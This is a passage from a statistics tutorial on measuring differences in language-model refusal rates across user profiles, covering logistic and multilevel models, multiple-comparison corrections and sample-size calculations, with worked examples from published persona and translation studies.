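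For refusal studies, the maximal model seems the better starting point. A loss of 9 percentage points in power matters, but researchers can make up for it by writing more requests, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Slopes are also likely to vary, since a disclosed illness is more relevant to a question about paracetamol than to one about pickpockets. However, both sets of simulations used continuous outcomes. Barr and colleagues warn that yes-or-no data carry less information, so maximal models fail more often and removing terms may be easier to justify.

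### From log-odds to percentage points

A coefficient of 0.2 on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds of refusal by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on the starting refusal rate.

| Propensity when anonymous | Propensity with the profile | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 23.4% | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| Average of the three: 24% | 26.9% | 2.9 points |

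For small coefficients, the change is approximately the coefficient times p(1 − p). It is largest at 50% and almost disappears near 0% and 100%.

To report an average effect in percentage points, researchers should convert the model's predictions to probabilities before averaging. For each request, they calculate the difference in the predicted probability of refusal between the two conditions, then average these differences. To estimate the effect for new requests and profiles, they draw many values of the random effects from the estimated distributions and average the differences over those draws.

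In the last row of the table, the conditional odds ratio, which holds for a given request, is 1.22 for all three requests. The average refusal rate rises from 24% to 26.9%, so the population-average odds ratio is only 1.17. Both are correct, but they differ because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear, and the gap widens as requests become more varied.

In the running example, the population-average and conditional odds ratios differ substantially. The population-average odds ratio is 1.19, from 184 refusals and 616 answers in one condition and 160 and 640 in the other. A model with a random request intercept gives a conditional odds ratio of 48/24 = 2.0, the ratio of the two kinds of discordant pair, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.3. The same 1,600 responses could therefore be reported as the profile "doubling the odds of refusal" or as it adding 3 percentage points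 to the refusal rate.

The fitted model has a baseline of about −5.7 in log-odds and a standard deviation of about 6.5 between request intercepts. A typical request therefore has a refusal probability of only 0.3% in the anonymous condition, but the average over all requests is 20% because the language model almost always refuses a minority of them. Setting the random effects to zero and converting to probabilities would give an effect of 0.3 percentage points instead of 3.

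Matuschek and colleagues point out that in balanced designs, the choice of random effects changes the standard errors but not the estimated effect. This holds for their linear models but not for logistic models. Here, adding a random intercept for each request raises the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.69 on the same data.

### Separation, singular fits and priors

Logistic models fail when a condition has no refusals or only refusals. Statisticians call this separation. The log-odds of a 0% refusal rate are minus infinity, so the fit keeps improving as the coefficient grows in magnitude. The software eventually stops and reports a large coefficient with a much larger standard error. The usual test divides the coefficient by its standard error, so the result is not significant however strong the evidence is.

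David Firth's method, a standard remedy, adds a mild penalty against extreme coefficients. For two separate groups of responses, this is equivalent to adding half a refusal and half an answer to each group. In the earlier example, the model refused 4 of 100 requests with a profile and none of 100 other requests without one. Firth's method changes the odds ratio from infinity to 9.4, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.5 to 176. Newcombe's interval for the percentage-point difference in refusal rates is easier to interpret.

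If each request has its own fixed coefficient, the estimates also become infinite for requests that a language model always refuses or always answers. A random intercept for each request keeps the estimates finite, because the intercepts are assumed to follow a normal distribution.

A singular fit is a different failure, in which the software estimates a variance as exactly zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. It is common with few profiles. Suppose the true effects of five profiles have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each effect is estimated independently with a standard error of 1 point. In at least a quarter of such studies, the software would estimate the variance between profiles as zero. Accepting that estimate would mean treating all profiles as having the same effect, which would make the standard error of the average effect too small.

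Researchers often respond by simplifying the model. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, a word-recognition study with 24 items per translation direction, used random intercepts only because maximal models gave singular fits. Barr and colleagues advise against dropping all the random slopes. They recommend first checking the data for errors, then removing the correlation between intercepts and slopes while keeping the slope for the effect of interest. In their simulations, models without correlations had almost the same false positive rates as maximal ones.

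If the anonymous condition is coded 0 and the profile condition 1, a model without the correlation assumes that log-odds vary more between requests when there is a profile. Coding the conditions as −0.5 and +0.5 avoids this assumption.

*Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* analyzed yes-or-no accuracy data more carefully. It used the maximal model where possible, reduced it step by step when it did not converge, noted each problem, and repeated the analyses with Bayesian models, which gave the same findings.

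Bayesian models handle both separation and singular fits through their priors. A prior centered on zero keeps a coefficient finite when there are no refusals. A prior on the standard deviation between profiles allows small values but keeps the estimate from being exactly zero. But the result can depend on the prior, especially with few profiles.

### Personas and a coefficient of −19.34

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted one of the largest regressions on refusals. They paired each of 12,701 texts, from three classification tasks, with ten randomly drawn combinations of a persona and one of nine prompt wordings. All 16 language models responded to every resulting prompt, giving about two million responses. The logistic regression had fixed effects for persona, task, wording and language model.

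The coefficient for both Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B was −19.34, relative to Llama2-13B. Taken literally, this would make their odds of refusal about one 250-millionth of Llama2-13B's, but about 127,000 responses per language model are too few to support such an estimate. The coefficient is a result of separation, since the published refusal rates for Qwen2.5-32B are 0% on all three tasks. These two coefficients are also the only ones for language models without a star for statistical significance, as expected when the standard error is very large.

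Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe the regression as regularized, which means it penalizes large coefficients. An effective penalty would have produced a coefficient much closer to zero, so the penalty was probably very weak or absent. The coefficient for Qwen2.5-7B is also hard to reconcile with its published refusal rate of 0.19% on the offensiveness task. Gemma-7B has the same rate on that task and a coefficient of −8.40.

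The persona coefficients are more informative, but they can mislead in another way. The coefficient for a Black persona is 2.62 relative to an atheist one, a conditional odds ratio of 13.7. Averaged over the language models, the refusal rates for these personas were 14.7% and 4.5%, a difference of 10 percentage points and an odds ratio of 3.7. The rates appear to cover only two of the three tasks, which may explain some of the gap between the two odds ratios, but most of it probably arises because the language models range from hardly ever refusing to refusing most of the time.

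The regression treats the 160 responses to each text as independent. A random intercept for each text would account for some texts provoking refusals whatever the persona. It would mainly widen the intervals for the task coefficients, since each text belongs to one task. The effect of a persona may also vary between texts. For example, a slur against one group may matter more when the persona belongs to that group. Adding a random persona effect for each text would account for this variation and widen the intervals for the persona coefficients. With more than 12,000 texts, however, the large persona differences would probably remain significant.

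Variation between language models is likely to matter more. The older Llama models that refused most often refused 48% of the time on average for Black personas, compared with 9% for the Gemma2 models. Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender personas. A single coefficient per persona averages over these differences. With random persona effects for each language model, a claim about language models in general would be based on 16 models from three companies. The models that almost never refuse would add little information about personas.

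No random effect could separate an identity from its wording here, because each identity had only one short description, such as "a Black person".

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for multilevel models of AI evaluations. Its software, also called *HiBayES*, reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool.

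The software estimates the model by drawing thousands of sets of parameters, in proportion to how well each agrees with the data and the priors. Researchers can calculate the average difference in percentage points for each draw and take the middle 95% of these differences as an interval, so converting from log-odds requires no extra theory. Before using the draws, they should check that several independent runs agree (a statistic called R-hat should be close to 1) and that the software reports few or no "divergences", which are signs that it could not explore some parameter values properly.

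In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 1,257 coding questions, with an estimated accuracy of 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated accuracy of 84%. A simple average over all questions would be 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions, while the multilevel estimate lies midway between the two domain accuracies. The example shows how to handle unequal groups, but it is not strong evidence against simpler methods, since a t-test also found a large difference between the domains.

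Luettgau and colleagues recommend mildly informative priors, checked before the analysis by simulating data from them. This check matters for refusals because the example's prior for overall accuracy puts about 95% of its weight between roughly 10% and 90%, a poor choice for refusal rates near 1%. Its prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Applied to profiles, this prior would imply that their effects typically differ by no more than about 3 points at a refusal rate of 20%. The example's thousands of responses per domain override this prior, but data from five profiles might not.

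Their rule for comparing two language models is also doubtful. Performance counts as different if the two 95% intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one lies entirely within the other. If a language model refuses 5 of 20 requests in one condition and 5 of 20 other requests in the other, the intervals coincide. The conditions would then count as equivalent, although the true difference could be as large as 27 points in either direction. An interval for the difference itself avoids this mistake.

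### Choosing between multilevel models and clustered standard errors

The clustered standard error is usually the better choice for the average difference between two conditions over many requests. It applies directly to the difference in percentage points and requires no assumption about how refusal propensities are distributed. A multilevel model usually assumes that the log-odds of refusal follow a normal distribution, which may fit badly if the requests fall into two groups, one almost always refused and the other almost always answered.

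*Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk that recommends generalized linear models, calls Miller's standard errors "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". The criticism is fair for complicated designs. Multilevel models can handle profiles and requests at once, unequal numbers of samples, and randomly drawn combinations, as in the persona study. They also estimate how much requests and profiles vary, which helps in planning the next study, and give steadier estimates for individual profiles.

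Multilevel models can also be more precise. NIST applied both approaches to 22 language models on three benchmarks. For accuracy on the wider population of questions, multilevel models gave similar estimates with narrower intervals but required more assumptions. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but the multilevel analysis showed that in one set their answers to each question were more consistent and the questions differed more in difficulty. In a refusal study, the same analysis would distinguish a language model that always refuses the same fifth of the requests and answers the rest from one that refuses each request a fifth of the time.

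*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares Bayesian multilevel models with the cluster bootstrap, among other methods. In tests of AI agents, the multilevel estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This is encouraging for small studies, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also makes estimates stable.

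With only five profiles, the usual test from a multilevel model tends to give p-values that are too small, as uncorrected clustered errors do, because it treats the estimated variance between profiles as exact. A Bayesian model accounts for the uncertainty in this variance, but with so few profiles its interval depends heavily on the prior. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider and a narrower prior and report all the results.

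## Corrections for testing many profiles

Refusal studies often test many profiles, and each test can produce a false positive. Suppose a researcher compares 20 profiles with the anonymous condition, none of the profiles affects the refusal rate, and the tests are independent. The probability that no test is significant at the 5% level is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

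The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. In the running example, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.0047. If that profile was one of 20, the corrected value is 0.094, which is no longer significant. The evidence about this profile is the same, but finding a p-value this small is much less surprising in 20 tests than in one.

### Choosing the family of tests

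A family is the set of tests that a correction covers. Researchers should define it before they see the data, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to leave out the tests that were not significant.

A family should contain every test that could have supported the same claim. If a study would have reported "the model refuses some users more often" no matter which of its 20 profiles showed a significant difference, all 20 belong in the family. Researchers can test one comparison without correction if they named it in advance as their main question.

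Models, tasks and definitions of refusal multiply the number of tests just as profiles do. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used 15 personas, 16 models and three tasks, which would allow 720 comparisons with a prompt that has no persona. When the task was to rate offensiveness, adding a persona raised refusals by 17 percentage points for Qwen1.5-32B and hardly at all for six other models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues warn that earlier persona studies might have reached very different results with another task or other models.

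Comparisons that researchers could have made but didn't report also count toward the number of tests. *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) discusses a study in which 52% of very attractive people's children were daughters, compared with 44% for everyone else (p = 0.015). The survey measured attractiveness on a five-point scale in several waves, which allowed about 20 equally natural comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the p-value to 0.3.

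### Cochran's Q as an overall test

Suppose the running example has 12 profiles instead of one, all tested on the same 800 requests with one sample per condition. The model still refuses 160 requests when the user is anonymous. With the 12 profiles, it refuses 188, 186, 184, 182, 180, 178, 172, 170, 168, 164, 158 and 154. The original profile is the one with 184 refusals. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the outcome differs on 72 requests between any two of the 13 conditions.

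Cochran's Q tests whether the refusal rates differ at all. It extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions and can be written as

Q = 2 × sum over conditions of (refusals − average refusals)² / D

where D is the average number of discordant pairs between two conditions. With two conditions, Q is exactly McNemar's chi-square. If the conditions don't matter, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of conditions. Here Q is 42.8 with 12 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.00002.

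This result shows that some conditions differ, but not which ones. It also doesn't justify testing each profile at the 5% level afterwards. If one of 20 profiles has a large effect, Q will nearly always be significant, and the other 19 tests can still produce false positives.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) used Cochran's Q in an early large comparison of refusals. They told seven models, all now outdated, to adopt one of 162 personas, such as an engineer or a gay person, and to answer questions from five data sets. Refusal rates differed significantly between personas (p < 0.001) for every model and data set, except when Zephyr, a small model, rated tweets for racism (p = 0.49).

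The 30 control personas, "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, are the more informative part of the design. On attitude questionnaires, where the researchers used the equivalent test for ratings, 35 of 49 tests were significant even among the controls. Rewording alone often produces a significant overall test, so such a result is weak evidence that identity matters.

Luz de Araujo and Roth compared the standard deviation of refusal rates within each category of persona, such as race or profession, with the standard deviation among the controls. The number of categories with a larger spread than the controls ranged from four of 12 for GPT-4 to all 12 for a Mistral model. The controls are a good basis for comparison, but counting every category with a larger spread is too lenient. If a category of five personas had the same underlying spread as the controls, its measured standard deviation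 would still exceed theirs about 40% of the time. If refusal rates are roughly normal, its standard deviation has to be about 1.6 times that of the controls before the p-value falls below 0.05.

Even a refusal rate clearly above the controls may be due to how the profile is worded. For example, Gemma-7B refused 28.7% of prompts as a "black person" but 3.0% as an "african-american person".

### Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

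To find out which profiles differ from the anonymous condition, researchers run a separate test for each and then correct the p-values. The chi-square version of McNemar's test gives 12 p-values, and the table shows the six smallest. The other six lie between 0.16 and 0.81.

| Profile | Discordant pairs | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 against 22 | 0.0010 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
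| B | 49 against 23 | 0.0022 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| C (the original) | 48 against 24 | 0.0047 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| D | 47 against 25 | 0.0095 | 0.11 | 0.086 | 0.029 |
| E | 46 against 26 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.044 |
| F | 45 against 27 | 0.034 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.068 |

Six profiles are significant without a correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm and five with Benjamini-Hochberg.

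Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, the next by 10, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the procedure raises it to match. Profile C passes because its factor is 10 instead of 12.

Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the family. To see why Holm's smaller factors still control it, suppose seven of the 12 profiles truly make no difference. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has passed at most the five others, so the factor is still at least seven. A false positive therefore requires one of seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, which has probability at most 7 × 0.05/7 = 5%. This holds however the tests depend on one another. Holm is the better default because it never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni.

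Benjamini-Hochberg multiplies the smallest p-value by 12/1, the next by 12/2, the next by 12/3, and so on. If a corrected value is higher than a later one, the procedure lowers it to match. This keeps the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the significant profiles over many studies, at or below 5%. The guarantee is weaker than Holm's, and it doesn't limit the chance that a particular profile is a false positive. Profile E only just passes and is more likely to be a false positive than Profile A.

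The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that allows any dependence multiplies the corrected p-values by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12 = 3.1, which would leave only profiles A and B significant. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a screening study whose findings will be retested, but researchers who plan to claim that a model treats a particular group worse should use Holm.

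Neither procedure fixes p-values that are already wrong. If the 800 requests come from 100 templates, the correction should use p-values computed with standard errors clustered by template.

Adding tests to a family barely changes Holm's adjusted p-values if most of the tests are clear-cut. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared the accuracy of nine language models and corrected for all 36 pairs, although only the eight pairs of neighbors in the ranking were of interest. Under Holm, 33 pairs differed clearly, so the remaining three p-values, each around 0.02 to 0.03, were multiplied by only 3, 2 and 1. All three adjusted p-values were 0.065. The factors would have been the same if the family had contained only the eight neighboring pairs. Bonferroni over all 36 pairs would have multiplied each of the three p-values by 36.

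### A refusal study with several families

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the family of tests and the correction procedure can matter. The study tested whether refusal depends on which part of a harmful prompt is translated. Either the part that asks for something ("write a script") or the part that names the harm ("exploit vulnerabilities") was translated into Chinese or Spanish, and the rest was left in English. A "swap" is the difference in refusals between these two versions, measured on up to 190 prompts.

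For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four swaps had effects of about 5 percentage points, with p-values of 0.013, 0.013 and 0.021. Zhou and colleagues had specified a family of six tests in advance: the four swaps and, for each model, the difference between its Spanish and Chinese swaps. One of these language differences had the smallest p-value, so the Holm correction multiplied that value by six. It multiplied the first 0.013 by five, giving 0.065, and raised the p-values of the other two swaps to the same level. None of the four swaps was significant after correction.

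They also corrected for all 46 tests on these two models. Every swap then had a p-value above 0.4 under Holm, while the two Spanish swaps had p-values of 0.037 under Benjamini-Hochberg. When a second judge model labeled the responses, both Spanish swaps remained significant after Holm correction even in the six-test family. Each family covers only one judge, so the corrections don't account for the extra chance of a significant result that a researcher would get by choosing the judge after seeing the results.

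After seeing these results, Zhou and colleagues added two more models. One of them, Mistral Small 4, refused 13.7 points more often when the asking part was in Spanish, and 28 of the 30 discordant pairs went in that direction. In a family of 12 tests across the four models, this was the only swap that remained significant after Holm correction, with a corrected p-value of 0.00001. They defined the family after seeing the first results, which would normally weaken the result. Here the choice of family makes no difference, though it does in borderline cases, because multiplying the uncorrected p-value by all 92 tests run on the four models with the main judge and measure still gives only 0.00008.

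### Comparisons that share one anonymous condition

All 12 comparisons in the running example subtract the same 160 anonymous refusals, so they share the noise in that number. With equal noise in every condition, half the noise in each difference comes from the anonymous condition, so any two differences have a correlation of 0.5.

Ten of the 12 profiles have more refusals than the anonymous run's 160, which could partly be because that run was unusually low. If it had given 166 refusals, still with 72 discordant pairs, the smallest p-value would have been 0.0095 instead of 0.0010, and neither Holm nor Benjamini-Hochberg would have found anything significant. A difference of six refusals is only one standard error for a single condition, excluding the variation that all conditions share.

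The shared noise makes false positives tend to occur together. If none of 20 profiles affects the refusal rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 42%, compared with 64% for independent tests. The average number of false positives is still one, so studies with at least one false positive average 2.4 of them. Several significant results in the same direction therefore support one another less than they seem to.

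Dunnett's test uses the known correlation between the differences to set a less strict cut-off than Bonferroni. The cut-off is based on how large the largest difference would be by chance if no profile mattered. For 12 profiles, a difference must be at least 2.77 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.87 for Bonferroni. The original profile's difference is 2.83 standard errors from zero, so it passes Dunnett's test, with a corrected p-value of 0.042. With 20 profiles, its corrected p-value would be 0.062 under Dunnett's test and 0.094 under Bonferroni.

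A permutation test of the largest difference does the same without assuming a normal distribution:

1. For each request, randomly shuffle the 13 responses among the 13 conditions.
2. Calculate all 12 differences from the anonymous condition, and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. The corrected p-value of a profile is the share of shuffles whose largest difference is at least as big as that profile's observed difference.

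Every shuffle has a single anonymous condition, so the test automatically accounts for the shared noise. As in the paired permutation test, each shuffle keeps repeated samples together and treats all versions of a reworded template the same way.

If some profiles have real effects, shuffling spreads their extra refusals over all conditions, which makes effects in the other profiles harder to detect. A stepwise version of the test avoids this by removing each significant profile, starting with the largest effect, and repeating the test on the rest.

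### The highest and the lowest of 32 profiles

Articles about refusal studies tend to mention the profiles with the most and fewest refusals, and this selection exaggerates how much profiles differ. If 32 profiles have the same true refusal rate, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is about 4.1 standard errors of a single rate, again leaving out the noise that all profiles share. A test that ignored the selection would give a gap of this size a p-value of about 0.003.

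In the running example, each profile's standard error in this sense is 0.75 points. If the 32 profiles did not differ at all, the gap between the highest and lowest would typically be 3.1 points, as large as the effect the example began with. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap would have to exceed about 5.3 standard errors, or 4 points.

Li and colleagues provide a real example, which gave their paper its title. In addition to testing demographic groups, they had GPT-3.5 write five fan biographies for each of the 32 teams in the National Football League. Los Angeles Chargers fans were refused more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5 percentage points on requests for censored information, 7 on right-leaning political requests and 10 on left-leaning ones.

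Li and colleagues report no significance test for this pair and no reason for choosing it in advance. The Chargers had the highest refusal rate of all 32 teams for every type of request, so Li and colleagues almost certainly picked them after seeing the results. The Tampa Bay Buccaneers, not the Eagles, had the lowest refusal rate for censored information, but the Chargers and Eagles are still one of 496 pairs that Li and colleagues could have reported.

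The study's error terms allow a rough check of whether chance could explain the gaps between teams. They imply a standard error of about 1.0 points for a team's refusal rate on censored information and 1.2 points on political requests. This assumes ten samples per biography and request, which fits the study's total of 225,000 requests. If all 32 teams had the same true refusal rate, the expected gap between the highest and lowest teams would be about 4 points on censored information and 5 points on political requests. The gap would exceed 5.4 and 6.6 points, respectively, only 5% of the time. Chance could easily explain the 5-point gap, but it is a weak explanation for the 7-point gap and a very weak one for the 10-point gap.

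The consistency across request types is stronger evidence. If the teams were identical and the three request types were independent, the probability that the same team came first in all three would be 32 × (1/32)³, or about 1 in 1,000. The consistency is also hard to attribute to inferred politics, which should raise refusals for one side's requests and lower them for the other's.

But the same five Chargers biographies preceded all three types of request, so the consistency may come from their wording and not from being a Chargers fan. If the true refusal rates of biographies for the same team have a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 32 equivalent teams is about 10 points. Testing new biographies for the two teams would show which explanation is right, and the gap would probably shrink.

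Another of the study's results avoids the problem of extremes because it comes from a single test that uses all 32 teams. The more Republican a team's fans are in reality, the more closely the refusals resembled those for declared conservatives (correlation 0.42, p = 0.02). Gelman and colleagues recommend the same approach for the study of attractive parents, with a regression on the whole five-point scale instead of a choice between categories.

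Selection matters much less when each rate is estimated precisely. In the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, each persona appeared with about 6,500 prompts in the two tasks on sensitive content. If all 15 personas had a true refusal rate of about 10%, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates would be at most 1.3 points. The actual gap was 10.5 points, from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person.

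### Partial pooling as an alternative

The corrections so far change the p-values and leave the estimates alone, so the profile that looks worst still has an exaggerated estimate. Gelman and colleagues propose fitting a multilevel model instead, which pulls the estimates toward their common average. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. In the simplest case,

pooled estimate = average + [ τ² / (τ² + s²) ] × (estimate − average)

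where τ² is the variance of the true effects across profiles and s² is the sampling variance of one profile's estimate. If the profiles truly differ a lot, the fraction is close to 1 and little changes. If the estimates vary no more than noise would make them, the fraction is close to 0 and all profiles get nearly the same estimate.

The 12 differences in the running example average 1.7 points and have a variance of 1.94. The noise of one profile contributes 0.75² = 0.56 to this variance, leaving 1.38 for τ². The fraction of the variance due to τ² is therefore 1.38/1.94 = 0.71.

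| Profile | Estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A (highest) | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |
| C (the original) | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Lowest of the 12 | −0.75 points | 0.0 points |

Pooling reduces the gap between the highest and lowest profiles from 4.25 to 3.0 points. It can't remove noise in the anonymous condition, which shifts all 12 estimates and their average together.

Gelman and colleagues argue that this addresses the real problem better than a correction does. They doubt that a true difference is ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about claiming an effect in the wrong direction or badly overstating its size. In refusal studies too, two different biographies are unlikely to have exactly the same effect.

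In a simulation of eight schools whose true effects varied little compared with the noise, ordinary tests of all 28 pairs found at least one significant difference in 47% of runs, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. A multilevel model found at least one in 5% of runs, and 89% had the right sign. When true differences are large, the model can support more confident claims than corrected tests do. It did so in a comparison of mathematics scores across US states, where the corrected tests controlled the false discovery rate.

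One objection is that the model does not guarantee a particular error rate. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* analyzed 201,600 simulated data sets and found that the family-wise error rate could exceed the chosen level. Even slightly unequal group sizes were enough to cause this when pooling was weak to moderate. Studies that send every request with every profile avoid most of this imbalance, unless many responses are missing.

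The results also depend on the assumptions. A post on Gelman's blog, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), notes that its argument assumes the prior and the data model are both correct. If 11 profiles mention hobbies and one mentions a conviction for arson, a model with normally distributed effects will pull the estimate for the arson profile toward those for the hobby profiles and understate a real effect. Giving each kind of profile its own average reduces this problem.

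Partial pooling also adjusts only for the comparisons inside the model. A model that pools 12 profiles does not adjust for a researcher trying three definitions of refusal and keeping the one with the clearest result. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman's later remark that, despite the title of the earlier paper, "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons". The post connects this remark to a paper by Gelman and Eric Loken on "forking paths", the many analysis choices that researchers might have made differently if the data had looked different.

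## How many requests, profiles and samples are needed

Researchers should choose the size of a study before they run it, based mainly on the smallest difference they would not want to miss. This matters because a study needs about nine times as much data to detect a difference of 1 percentage point as to detect one of 3.

A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimated difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly that large, the estimate falls short half the time, so the power is only 50%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. A power of 80% therefore requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

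minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × standard error

The running example has a standard error of 1.06 points, so its minimum detectable difference is 3.0 points.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this reasoning to public rankings of language models. On one benchmark of 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B scored 0.46 points higher than Llama-3-8B, with a p-value of 0.049 from McNemar's chi-square test. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take 20,255 questions, about twice as many as the benchmark has.

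### From a difference to a number of requests

If the two conditions use different requests, the squared standard error is the sum of the two binomial variances divided by the number of requests in each condition. Setting the difference δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of requests gives

requests per condition = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For 20% against 23%, this is 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,940 requests in each condition.

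For paired requests, R. J. Connor published a formula in 1987 that needs only δ and the discordant share ψ, the proportion of requests that produce discordant pairs. The derivation uses the earlier scores of +1, −1 and 0, whose mean is δ. The squared score is 1 for discordant pairs and 0 for the rest, so its mean is ψ and the variance of a score is ψ − δ².

McNemar's test assumes that there is no difference, so it uses a variance of ψ. With R requests, the result is significant if the observed difference is above 1.96√(ψ/R). In 80% of studies, the observed difference is above δ − 0.84√((ψ − δ²)/R). The power is 80% when these two thresholds coincide:

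δ − 0.84 √( (ψ − δ²)/R ) = 1.96 √( ψ/R )

Solving for R gives

R = [ 1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²) ]² / δ²

With the running example's discordant share of 9%, detecting 3 points takes about 780 requests. With a share of 15%, it takes about 1,300.

| True difference | Separate requests, per condition | Paired, 5% discordant | Paired, 9% discordant | Paired, 15% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 3,920 | 7,060 | 11,800 |
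| 2 points | 6,510 | 980 | 1,760 | 2,940 |
| 3 points | 2,940 | 430 | 780 | 1,310 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 155 | 280 | 470 |

The column for separate requests assumes an anonymous refusal rate of 20%. The paired columns hold for any refusal rate, because the rate affects the paired test only through the discordant pairs. Detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times as many requests.

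A larger discordant share gives the test more flips to use, but Kübler and colleagues point out that it also lowers the power to detect a given difference. At 9% discordance, a 3-point difference means that 6% of requests flip one way and 3% the other, a ratio of two to one. At 15%, 9% flip one way and 6% the other, which is closer to the even split expected by chance.

The more strongly the two conditions agree, the more pairing reduces the number of requests needed. In 40 comparisons between open models, Kotawala found that an unpaired analysis would have needed 1.3 to 5.4 times as many questions as a paired one, with a median of 2.15. In the running example, the factor is 3.8. Power calculators for two independent proportions, including the closed-form option in Chandrahas's evaluation software, therefore give sample sizes that are often far too large for a paired study.

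The formula seems accurate enough for planning, although it relies on normal approximations. Kotawala checked it on three pairs of models whose answers to every question were known. For each pair, Kotawala calculated the required number of questions, drew that many at random 1,000 times, and ran McNemar's test on each draw. The test was significant in 80% to 83% of draws. With 20% fewer questions, power fell to about 70%, and with 20% more it rose to about 88%. In separate simulations with 500 pairs, the chi-square and mid-p versions of the test had a median power of 79% where the formula predicted 80%. The exact version had 76%, so a study using it needs somewhat more requests.

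### Estimating the discordant share from a pilot

Researchers rarely know the discordant share in advance. They can estimate it by sending a small random sample of the requests in both conditions and counting how many are refused in only one.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many requests a study needs. If 9 of 100 requests flip, the Wilson interval for the discordant share runs from 4.8% to 16.2%, so detecting a 3-point difference could take anywhere from 420 to 1,410 requests. If 27 of 300 flip, the range narrows to between 540 and 1,110. A cautious researcher plans for the upper half of the range.

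Suppose researchers use 783 requests because they expect a discordant share of 9%. If the true share is 15%, the power to detect a 3-point difference is 58% instead of 80%. If it is 5%, the power is 97%, and they have used more requests than they needed. Overestimating the difference lowers the power even more, to 46% if the profile adds 2 points instead of 3.

Some calculators require the correlation between the two responses to a request instead of the discordant share. In the running example, this correlation is 0.74 and the comparison needs about 780 requests. It would need about 1,070 if the correlation were 0.64, and 480 if it were 0.84. The discordant share is easier to work with because researchers can count it directly.

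The difference observed in the pilot is too imprecise to use as the target. With 100 requests, its standard error is about 3 points, so a true difference of 3 points could easily appear as 0 or 6. A study planned around 6 points would then be about a quarter of the size needed to detect the true difference.

Researchers can also adjust the plan during the study. Halfway through, they can count the discordant pairs without looking at their direction and add requests if the share is higher than expected. This does not distort McNemar's test, because under the null hypothesis each discordant pair is equally likely to go in either direction, however many pairs there are. Looking at the direction and stopping once the result is significant would raise the false positive rate. Some tests allow this, but in Kotawala's analysis of a benchmark with 12,032 questions, the version that stays valid at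 every look raised the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15.

### New requests or repeated samples

Researchers can also reduce the standard error by drawing several samples for each request. Miller gives a formula that separates the two kinds of variation and allows different numbers of samples in each condition. In the terms used here, it is

R = 7.85 × ( request variance + s²ₐ/Kₐ + s²ₚ/Kₚ ) / δ²

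Here s²ₐ and s²ₚ are the average sampling variances in the anonymous and profile conditions, and Kₐ and Kₚ are the numbers of samples per request.

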